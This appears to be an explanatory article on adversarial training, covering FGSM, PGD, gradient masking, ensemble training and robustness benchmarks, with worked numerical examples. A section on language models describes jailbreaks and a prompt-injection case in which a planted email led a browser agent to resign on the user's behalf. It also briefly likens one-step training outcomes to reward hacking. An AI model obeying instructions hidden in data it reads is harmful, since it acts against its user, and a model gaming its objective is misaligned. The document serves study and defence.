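# Adversarial training: finding flaws during training and choosing which attack to train against

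## What is adversarial training, and what does the attack do in it?

In adversarial training, an attack algorithm repeatedly searches for inputs that the current version of a machine-learning model gets wrong, and the training procedure then adjusts the model to answer them correctly. An input deliberately changed or written to make a model fail is called an *adversarial example*. Researchers first tried the method on image classifiers in 2013 and 2014, and AI companies now use it to make language models harder to hijack.

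*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known adversarial example. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted the colour values by 0.007 up or down, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees the same panda.

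Text can't be changed in invisibly small steps, because a character either changes or doesn't, but changing one character can be enough to fool a model. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that sorts news stories by subject. The classifier labelled a sentence about the township of Soweto celebrating its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism" as world news, with 57% confidence. When "mood" was changed to "mooP", it chose science and technology with 95% confidence. Such edits barely affected how well people sorted the same kind of stories. The median accuracy of crowd workers fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

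### What the attacker may do

An attack is only interesting relative to a *threat model*, which states what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. Without one, anyone could make a classifier fail on a picture of a panda by painting over the panda. In the panda example, the attacker may change every pixel, but by no more than 0.007. This limit is the *perturbation budget*, written ε, and it needs a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. Much of the work on images uses the max norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead counted characters and let the attacker alter at most 10% of those in a document.

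The budget should also allow only changes that leave the correct answer the same. Swapping "good" for "bad" in a film review changes the review's meaning, so a classifier that changes its output in response hasn't made a mistake. For images, a small max-norm budget is a convenient but rough approximation of "looks the same to a person", because rotating a picture slightly changes many pixels a lot without changing its content.

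Some attacks, such as writing an email that an AI agent will later read, have no original input to stay close to. For these, the threat model has to specify where the attacker may write. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker insert text into untrusted data such as emails and web pages. The attacker knows the user's request but cannot alter it.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A *white-box* attacker knows all of it, including the model's internal parameters, and can calculate how each part of the input affects the output. A *black-box* attacker can usually only send inputs and see the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, calls black-box attacks the most practical and recommends white-box attacks for testing against the worst case. Biggio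 and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that even a black-box attacker knows something about the system. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals. Such an attacker can train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the results on the real target.

### Repairing afterwards or searching beforehand

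When spam filter makers only reacted to attacks, they made each repair after the spam had already reached people's inboxes. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting their messages inside attached images, where text filters could not read them. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added noise to the images.

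Biggio and Roli recommend that designers play the attacker themselves before deployment, repeatedly identifying threats, simulating attacks and devising countermeasures. *Red-teaming* is the part of this process that finds a system's failures, by attacking it on its developer's behalf. Adversarial training automates both finding and repairing failures during the training run.

A developer who searches for attacks beforehand has better access to the system than most outsiders. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that reads the target agent's reasoning traces, which the company does not disclose to outside users. But the search covers only the threats that somebody thought to include. A spam filter designer who simulated only misspelt words would have missed image spam. OpenAI therefore also adds techniques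 it observes in real attacks to its search.

### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make its average loss small. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that measures how badly the model does on input $x$ when the correct answer is $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that average:

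$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the formula, $S$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows, for instance all δ with no coordinate larger than ε in absolute value. The attack performs the *inner maximisation*, which searches $S$ for the change that gives the current model its highest loss. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that highest loss over the data, and the *outer minimisation* searches for parameters that make the average small. If the highest loss at a given input is small, no allowed attack succeeds there, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

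In practice, training alternates between the two:

1. Draw a batch of inputs with their correct labels.
2. Run the training attack against the model as it now stands, and get a changed input $x+\delta$ for each $x$.
3. Compute the loss on the changed inputs, keeping the original labels.
4. Adjust θ a little in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Go back to the first step and attack the adjusted model afresh.

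Methods differ in the third step. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and attacked inputs equal weight in the loss so that the model would keep training on ordinary data. The fifth step separates adversarial training from adding some attacks to the training data. Meta-SecAlign, a language model defended against hijacking, learned from injected instructions that its developers placed in the data with a fixed template. Chen and colleagues instead had an attacker search for instructions that would hijack the model.

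For a deep network, the second step is only approximate. The attack finds an input with high loss, but not necessarily the highest, so a model can learn to resist the attack used in training and still fail against a better one.

### A linear model, worked through

The approximation is exact for a linear model. For example, suppose a classifier with weights $w = (2, -3, 1)$ answers +1 when the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ is positive and −1 when it is negative. The input $x = (1,\ 0.2,\ 0.4)$ has the correct label +1. Its weighted sum is $2 - 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8$, which is the margin, or the amount by which the model gets the answer right.

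Now suppose the attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε. To lower the sum as much as possible, the attacker reduces the first and third coordinates, which have positive weights, and raises the second, which has a negative weight, each by the full ε. Each change lowers the sum by ε times the size of the weight, so the margin falls by $\varepsilon(2+3+1) = 6\varepsilon$. No other permitted change lowers the margin more, because each coordinate already contributes its largest possible reduction.

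| Budget ε | Worst input | Margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.2, 0.4) | 1.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | (0.6, 0.6, 0) | −0.6 | 1.04 |

At ε = 0.2 the model is still right. At ε = 0.4 it misclassifies the input, and the break-even point is 0.3.

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, finds the same worst case without anyone inspecting the weights:

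$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each coordinate of the input increases. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, the gradient at our input is about −0.14 times $w$, or (−0.28, 0.43, −0.14). Its signs are (−, +, −), which match the attack in the table. With a linear model, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so one step is enough. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction as the input moves, so FGSM's single step may miss the worst input.

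The same numbers can illustrate the outer step. At ε = 0.4, a gradient step of size 1 on the attacked input (0.6, 0.6, 0) changes the weights to about (2.39, −2.61, 1) and improves the worst margin from −0.6 to −0.14. A second attack and gradient step raise it to +0.25, so no permitted change to this input now makes the model misclassify it. Training has reduced the size of the weight on the second coordinate, which the attacker can change by twice its value, and increased the weight on the first, which the attacker can change by less than half its value.

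Two points from this example also apply to real networks. First, an attack does more damage when the input has more coordinates. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784, and with weights of the same average size, a budget of only 0.001 would shift the sum by about 1.6. Second, random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. If each of the example's three coordinates moves up or down by 0.4 at random, only one of the eight combinations causes an error.

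Goodfellow and colleagues found the same on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while adversarial training with FGSM cut it to 17.9%. The adversarially trained network was tested on the same attack it had trained on, so 17.9% is a favourable figure.

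### From image classifiers to language models

Biggio and Roli date the first work on attacking learned classifiers to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by changing a few well-chosen words in an email. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep image networks have the same weakness, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They also trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs, but this was impractical because each attack required a slow optimisation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced a year later, needed only one gradient calculation. Mądry and colleagues then replaced the single step with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps.

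Language models are harder to attack in this way. They read text as *tokens*, which are often words or pieces of words, and represent each token by an *embedding*, a vector of numbers. A gradient can indicate how to change the embedding, but the result usually matches no token, and an attacker who has to send text needs real tokens. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the gradient to estimate which swap of characters would raise the loss most. Training on such swaps cut their attacker's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. Chen and colleagues say that having to search through discrete tokens is one reason adversarial training takes even more computation for language models than for image classifiers.

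Most of the attacks that matter for language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a *jailbreak*, the user writes a prompt that gets the model to do something it was trained to refuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats jailbreaks as part of the same line of research as the image attacks, and describes how researchers have moved from writing them by hand to automated search. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides an instruction in data that the model reads, and the user is the victim. For example, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email telling an agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against this class of attack and released it to all users of its Atlas browser. Anthropic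 also trains its Claude models on injections in simulated web pages and rewards them for refusing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

### Measuring the result

For classifiers, the usual measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under a stated test attack. The score depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues' network scored 46% against the strongest white-box attacks they tried and more than 64% against black-box ones.

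For language models, researchers more often report the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts or cases in which the attacker gets the behaviour they want. The rate per case depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker is allowed. Chen and colleagues allow 800 per task. If an attack worked once in a thousand independent attempts, an attacker with 800 attempts would succeed on about 55% of tasks, so the same model can have a tiny ASR per attempt and a large one per task.

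OpenAI built an attacker model called GPT-Red, which it says sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI had integrated GPT-Red into the training of its production models, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injections, the company's term for attacks sent straight through the chat. In August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, while instructions hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. GPT-Red had helped to train Sol, so an attacker with a different approach could succeed more than 0.05% of the time.

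## Why does the choice of attack change the model that results?

The objective of adversarial training contains the highest loss that any permitted change can cause, but the training procedure never sees that number. It sees only the loss on the input that the training attack returns. Since that input is itself a permitted one, its loss can't be higher than the maximum:

$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta_{\text{attack}},\, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

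Each training step therefore reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The bound can fall because the worst-case loss fell, meaning the model became more robust, or because the attack got worse at finding bad inputs. The parameters θ affect both, since the attack relies on the gradients of the model being trained. A developer can't tell from the training loss alone which of the two happened.

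### One large step against many small ones

Suppose an input has a single coordinate, which the attacker may change by any δ between −1 and 1, and the model's loss is $3+\delta-2\delta^2$. The slope of the loss at δ = 0 is 1, so FGSM increases δ as far as allowed, to δ = 1. The loss there is 2, lower than the loss of 3 at the original input.

An attack that moves in steps of 0.05 and recalculates the slope after each one does better. It climbs to δ = 0.25, where the slope is zero and the loss reaches its true maximum of 3.125.

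Now let training adjust the curvature, so that the loss is $3+\delta-c\,\delta^2$ and $c$ is a parameter of the model.

| Curvature c | Loss that FGSM finds | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.125 |

At c = 0.5, FGSM finds the worst input exactly. If training against FGSM then raises c to 2, the training loss drops by 1.5 but the worst-case loss drops by only 0.375. The loss and slope at the original input are still 3 and 1, so checking them would not reveal this gap. Extra curvature would lower the training loss much less under the small-step attack, so training against that attack would be more likely to change some other parameter, and the two attacks can therefore produce different models from the same threat model and data.

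### Danskin's theorem

Even with a perfect attack, it isn't obvious that the training loop reduces the worst-case loss. The loop finds the worst input and holds it fixed while adjusting θ to lower the loss there, but a different input may be the worst once θ changes.

By Danskin's theorem (1967), if a single input is the worst one, the worst-case loss changes at the same rate as the loss at that input held fixed. For a small enough step, training can therefore ignore how the attack would respond to the change in the model. Mądry and colleagues used the theorem to argue that the gradient at a solution of the inner maximisation gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls.

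In the example above, the worst input at c = 2 is δ = 0.25, and raising c lowers the loss there at a rate of $\delta^2 = 1/16$. The worst-case loss, $3 + 1/(4c)$, falls at the same rate. If we instead take the gradient at δ = 1, where FGSM ended up, we get a rate of 1, which is sixteen times too large. Training with that gradient would push the curvature up far more strongly than the reduction in worst-case loss justifies.

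So the guarantee doesn't hold when the attack misses the maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to training with projected gradient descent (PGD), because PGD solves the inner problem only approximately. It reports that such training still works well in practice against the kind of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues make a weaker claim, that if the attack has found a real adversarial example, a gradient step lowers the loss on that example. The loss on other permitted inputs may still rise.

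A second gap remains even when the attack is perfect. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gives a counterexample to Mądry and colleagues' argument. In the counterexample, a gradient descent step computed at an optimal adversarial example increases the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. This can happen when several adversarial examples tie for the highest loss.

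Suppose changes A and B tie for the highest loss, and the gradients of the loss with respect to two parameters are (2, 1) at A and (−1, 1) at B. A training step of size 0.1 against A alone moves the parameters by (−0.2, −0.1). The loss at A falls by 0.5, but the loss at B rises by 0.1, so B is now the worst case. A smaller step would still raise the loss at B, but by less.

The full theorem also suggests a fix. For losses that are convex in the parameters, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states that the possible slopes of the worst-case loss include every weighted average of the gradients at the tied inputs. In the example, one third of A's gradient plus two thirds of B's gives (0, 1), and a step of 0.1 against that direction lowers both losses by 0.1. Latorre and colleagues based a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction, on this idea. *Extreme Miscalibration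 and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how to adapt it to text models by collecting a finite set of adversarial examples and searching for the best combination of their gradients.

How much this matters in practice is unclear. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues saw robustness rise faster early in training than with PGD. But they found that PGD still did better on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, two very common components, and they say current theory can't explain why.

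### Is the attack maximising the right thing?

So far "worst" has meant "highest loss", but developers care about whether the model gets the answer wrong, and a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. Training uses the loss because an error count jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient. The loss is a smooth substitute, usually the *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

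Robey, Pappas and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) that cross-entropy is a suitable substitute for classification error for the defender, but not for the attacker. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so a defender who lowers cross-entropy also lowers that bound. An attacker who raises cross-entropy raises the bound too, but this doesn't guarantee that the error rises.

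They illustrate this with two possible outputs of a classifier. Put numbers into their example, with ten classes of which the first is correct:

- Output A gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09, and the other eight classes 0.10 each. The model is barely right, and its cross-entropy is 2.21.
- Output B gives the correct class 0.49 and one rival 0.51. The model is wrong, and its cross-entropy is 0.71.

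An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose A and miss the error at B.

The usual formulation is a *zero-sum* game, in which the attacker tries to raise the same quantity the defender tries to lower. Robey and colleagues give them different objectives: the defender still minimises cross-entropy, but the attacker maximises the *negative margin*, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. An input has an adversarial example exactly when its largest negative margin within the budget is above zero, and the perturbed input that reaches that maximum is one. Their attack, BETA, runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the best result, so on CIFAR-10 it needs nine searches where an ordinary attack needs one. Each search can still miss its own maximum, so the new objective removes one source of error but not the lower-bound problem.

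For attacks on finished models, the evidence supports the objection. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) attacked the same CIFAR-10 network with different objectives, using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The network's robust accuracy was 70.28% when the attack maximised cross-entropy and 68.23% when it used a margin-based loss. Aiming at one wrong class after another lowered it to 67.29%, but took 1,938 seconds instead of about 275. Starting with cross-entropy, then switching to the margin loss with a few extra steps in between, gave 67.44% and took about as long as the faster attacks.

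The gain is smaller for training. Robey and colleagues trained models against ten-step BETA and ten-step PGD, then tested both with forty-step PGD. At the end of training, the BETA model scored 45.00% and the PGD model 39.45%. Against APGD, the difference was only 1.5 points. The PGD model's best checkpoint scored 45.91% against forty-step PGD, slightly above BETA's best of 45.22%. Its later decline is *robust overfitting*, in which robust accuracy on test data peaks and then falls as training continues. A developer who saves the best checkpoint therefore gets most of the benefit without changing the attacker's objective.

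### Gradient masking and label leaking

The curvature example is a small case of *gradient masking*, in which a model's gradients mislead an attack even though inputs that break the model still exist. The gradient at the original input is correct, but it describes only the area close to that input, and a large step goes outside that area.

In Robey and colleagues' results, a network trained on the one-step attack FGSM correctly classified 94.22% of FGSM examples at the end of training, but no APGD examples. The best checkpoint from the same training method classified 41.56% correctly under APGD. Researchers call this kind of sudden collapse catastrophic overfitting.

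The 94.22% accuracy on attacked images is suspicious even without the second attack's result, because the same network scored only 75.43% on unchanged images. An attack should make images harder to classify, but this one made them easier.

One explanation for such a pattern is *label leaking*. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate its gradient, so the change it makes can carry information about that label. For the earlier linear classifier with weights (2, −3, 1), FGSM changes an input labelled +1 by (−ε, +ε, −ε) and an input labelled −1 by (+ε, −ε, +ε). A more flexible model could learn to recognise these two changes and infer the label from them, without learning anything about the original input. It would then do very well on FGSM examples but gain no protection against an attacker who makes a different change.

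A developer can reduce the leak by choosing an attack that doesn't use the correct label. The *single-step least-likely class method*, or Step-LL, takes one step towards the class that the model considers least likely. But a study of large image classifiers showed that training against Step-LL doesn't prevent gradient masking.

### What one-step training did to a large classifier

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined an Inception v3 network that earlier researchers had trained with Step-LL on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Those researchers had found that the network was robust to one-step attacks. They had also found that many-step attacks broke it but rarely transferred between models, so they had concluded that it should resist black-box attackers.

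Tramèr and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible model can reach a very low loss under one-step training in two ways. Either no permitted change to the input causes a high loss, or such changes exist but a single gradient step doesn't find them. They call the second outcome a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer didn't intend.

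Several measurements pointed to the degenerate minimum:

- On a standard Inception v3, Step-LL reached on average 19% of the loss that a many-step attack found. On the adversarially trained network it reached 7%.
- The directions chosen by one-step and many-step attacks became less alike. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.
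- The gradients hadn't vanished. Their average size rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss around the images was steep but sharply curved.

Step-LL also produced weaker examples when it used the adversarially trained network, so the network had done more than memorise what such examples look like. Examples made with a standard Inception v3 caused an undefended Inception v4, which had never trained on the attack, to misclassify 39.2% of images. Examples made with the adversarially trained network reduced that to 31.1%.

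This made the network look much safer than it was. Step-LL calculated with full access to the network caused errors on 26.6% of images, compared with 69.6% for the standard network. When the same attack was calculated on the undefended Inception v4 and then transferred, it caused errors on 36.3%. The transferred attack worked better, despite using less information about the network, because the network's own gradients were a poor guide to which changes would cause errors.

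Tramèr and colleagues then got around the masking with a simple attack. It uses half of its perturbation budget on a random step, to leave the sharply curved region, and the other half on a gradient step. This raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random one gave 58.3%, so on this network a random first step worked better than a gradient step.

### Taking attacks from other models

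If the model in training can weaken the attacks computed on it, one remedy is to compute some of them on models it can't influence. *Ensemble adversarial training* uses networks that have already finished training. For each batch, it randomly picks either the current model or one of these fixed networks, and replaces half of the images with Step-LL examples computed on that model. The current model can lower its loss on examples from the fixed networks only by classifying them correctly.

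Tramèr and colleagues tested the resulting models with attacks transferred from three other networks that were not used in training. The table gives error rates at a max-norm budget of 16/256, and the last column shows the error rate under the most damaging transferred attack.

| Network and training | Unchanged images | One-step attack with full access | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
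| Inception v3, standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

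Ensemble training made the networks more vulnerable to the one-step attack with full access and less vulnerable to transferred attacks. The greater vulnerability is partly a good sign, because the one-step attack was working again. On the ensemble-trained Inception v3 in the table, Step-LL reached 18% of the many-step loss, close to the 19% it reached on the standard network. The other reason is that training included fewer examples of that attack. Ensemble training also slightly reduced accuracy on unchanged images and took longer.

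The networks were still not robust to an attacker with full access. Many-step attacks, and the attack with a random first step, caused about as many errors as they had on the one-step network. Tramèr and colleagues defended the method as protection against black-box attackers, and it did well against them at first. Their Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on attacked images. But the images were easy, and the network scored 97.9% on them without any attack.

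In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that later black-box attacks had cut the accuracy of their most robust network to 22%. The new attacks transferred better between models, for example by using momentum or by altering the images while calculating gradients. This fits the method's theoretical guarantee, which covers future attackers only if they aren't much stronger on average than the ones used in training. Using fixed source models stops the trained model from weakening the attacks it trains on, but doesn't make those attacks stronger. In the same note, Tramèr and colleagues also called many-step adversarial training the state of the art for a fixed type of change.

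### Telling real robustness from a broken attack

A test attack, like a training attack, can miss adversarial examples. If it finds one, the model has failed on that input, but if it finds none, one may still exist. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, note that computing the exact figure is intractable in general. A *certificate* helps give a lower bound by proving that no permitted change to an input alters the model's answer. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that certificates are often conservative and may fail to prove robustness that exists. Most evaluations therefore rely on attacks and try to make them as strong as possible.

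Masking leaves detectable signs. Extra gradient steps should help an attacker, and full access to the model should help more than access to a substitute. If a transferred attack or a random step works better than an attack that uses the model's own gradients, as happened with the one-step Inception v3, the gradients are probably misleading. The evaluator can then restart the attack from several random points, since a single start may get stuck, and can also try an attack that uses no gradients.

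Some defences mask gradients by design, for instance by rounding the input so that small changes don't affect the output, or by adding randomness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) developed attacks for both in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. If a step such as rounding has no useful gradient, the attacker runs it as normal but uses a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient. If the model is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. These are adaptive attacks, because the attacker has to know the defence and fit the method to it.

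Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two evaluators may not do them equally well. *AutoAttack*, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a standard alternative that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD with the *difference of logits ratio*, a margin between the model's raw class scores (its logits) divided by another gap between scores.
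3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, aiming at particular wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's outputs.

The second attack uses a ratio of score gaps to counter a simple kind of masking. Suppose the correct class scores 2 higher than its only serious rival. Multiplying all the model's scores by 100 leaves its decisions unchanged but lowers the rival's probability from about 12% to about $10^{-87}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy also becomes zero. The ratio doesn't change, because both gaps grow by the same factor. The fourth attack covers cases in which every gradient is misleading.

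RobustBench applies AutoAttack to published defences and ranks them on a public leaderboard. Croce and colleagues found that many of the original papers had greatly overstated how robust their defences were. To keep a single standard test meaningful, they exclude models that have generally zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an input. They acknowledge that the leaderboard therefore can't show whether a defence of an excluded type works.

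The standard test still overestimated the robustness of one model that met all three conditions. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. The main warning sign was that Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, and the figure fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now gives a warning that a model may need an adaptive attack whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

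A standard test also fixes a single perturbation budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured robust accuracy across a range of budgets, using attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each input. The defences' rankings depended heavily on the budget. As it varied, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places under the Euclidean norm, and all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two under the max norm.

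They also let the evaluator choose how much computation to use. Their three combinations of attacks make up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per input, where a *query* is one forward or backward pass through the model. More queries can only lower the measured robustness, so if a new defence already looks worse after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000, the evaluator can stop there.

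The largest combination sometimes found considerably more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did. Under the Euclidean norm, which one ImageNet model had not been trained on, that model's accuracy under attack was 20.3% with AutoAttack and 15.5% with the combination. Under the max norm, AutoAttack at its usual budget was slightly stronger, by an average of 0.2 points on 13 models that Scionis and colleagues had held back for testing. So for well-studied defences under that norm, the standard figures are probably close to what current gradient-based attacks can achieve.

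However, all the attacks in their collection use gradients, so Scionis and colleagues say it can't faithfully test defences that hide their gradients. They suggest adding black-box attacks. Until those are added, a developer who suspects gradient masking still needs a black-box attack such as Square Attack, or an attack fitted to the defence.

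## Why did projected gradient descent become the standard training attack?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient steps, so it can find damaging inputs that FGSM's single large step misses. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues showed that networks trained against PGD also resisted the other attacks they tried. Their results held up when stronger attacks broke many rival defences, although training with PGD takes several times more computation.

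### The algorithm, step by step

For a max-norm budget, one step of PGD is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x^t$ is the changed input after $t$ steps, and α is the step size. Π is the *projection*, which replaces an input outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. The attack climbs the loss, but its name contains "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. The full procedure is:

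1. Start at a random point inside the budget, by adding a random number between −ε and ε to each coordinate.
2. Calculate the gradient there and move every coordinate by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any coordinate that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keep it within the range of valid pixel values.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times.
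5. If there is computation to spare, restart from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

For example, suppose a pixel has the value 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The random start puts the pixel at 105, and making it brighter raises the loss. Two steps take it to 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient now changes sign, the next step lowers it to 106. All the other pixels move at the same time.

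PGD closely resembles the *basic iterative method*, which *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced, but adds a random start. The earlier method starts at the original image, changes each pixel by 1 (on a scale from 0 to 255) at every step, and clips the result to the budget, ε. It takes ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever is smaller, which is enough to reach the edge of the budget. Against an undefended Inception v3, it lowered accuracy more than FGSM did at budgets below 48.

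| Attack, with ε = 8 | Starting point | Steps | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Original image | 1 | 8 |
| Basic iterative method | Original image | 10 | 1 |
| PGD, as used to train on CIFAR-10 | Random point in the budget | 7 | 2 |

The step size must suit the number of steps. Large steps can jump back and forth over a peak in the loss, while small ones may run out before they reach it. Seven steps of 2 can move a pixel by up to 14, enough to reach the limit from its original value but not to get from one limit to the other. For some longer tests, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of 0.025ε, so the attack could reach the limit from any starting point. Because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, the step size doesn't need adjusting for how steep the loss is.

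A random start matters when the loss has several peaks. Suppose an attacker may change one coordinate by any δ between −1 and 1, and the loss has a low peak at δ = −0.5, a dip at 0.1 and a higher peak at 0.8. Small steps from the original input, at δ = 0, always lead to the low peak. A random start lands on the higher peak's side of the dip 45% of the time, and at least one of five random starts does so 95% of the time.

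During training, Mądry and colleagues attacked each image from a single random start, and drew a new start on each of the many passes over the data. In testing, they found that extra steps and extra starts both helped the attacker. The table gives the robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 of their MNIST network, which they trained with 40 attack steps of size 0.01.

| Steps in the test attack | 1 start | 20 starts |
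|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

### Many peaks of similar height

The loss of a deep network can have many peaks within the budget, so it wasn't obvious that PGD would find a good one. Mądry and colleagues first ran it from 20 random starts around the same image. The loss rose quickly in every run and levelled off at similar values. They then took five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each image. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and PGD-trained networks, though the losses were much lower on the PGD-trained ones.

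The runs ended at different peaks. The distances between their end points were close to the expected distance between two random points in the budget, and the changes pointed in directions about 90 degrees apart. On a straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The attack can therefore raise the loss by about the same amount in many different ways, so it matters little which one it finds.

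From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no *first-order* attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients, will find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all first-order attacks. They add that nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning uses first-order methods, so attackers have few better tools.

The experiments don't rule out an isolated peak with a much higher loss, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. If each random start had a 3 in 100,000 chance of leading to such a peak, the experiment would have had a 95% chance of finding it. But a peak could be much harder to hit without being especially narrow. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a region that spans 99% of the allowed range of each value fills only about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of the budget's volume. Random starts would almost never land in that region,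 so PGD would find the peak only if the gradients outside the region led there.

The conjecture also doesn't cover attackers who use no gradients. Mądry and colleagues attacked the MNIST network with PGD under a Euclidean budget, which they had not used in training. PGD failed to find adversarial examples even at a budget of 4.5, which is large enough to change which digit a person sees. An attack that used only the network's predictions, not its gradients, showed that the network was much more fragile than the PGD results suggested. PGD had probably failed because the network's gradients were masked.

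### What PGD training achieved

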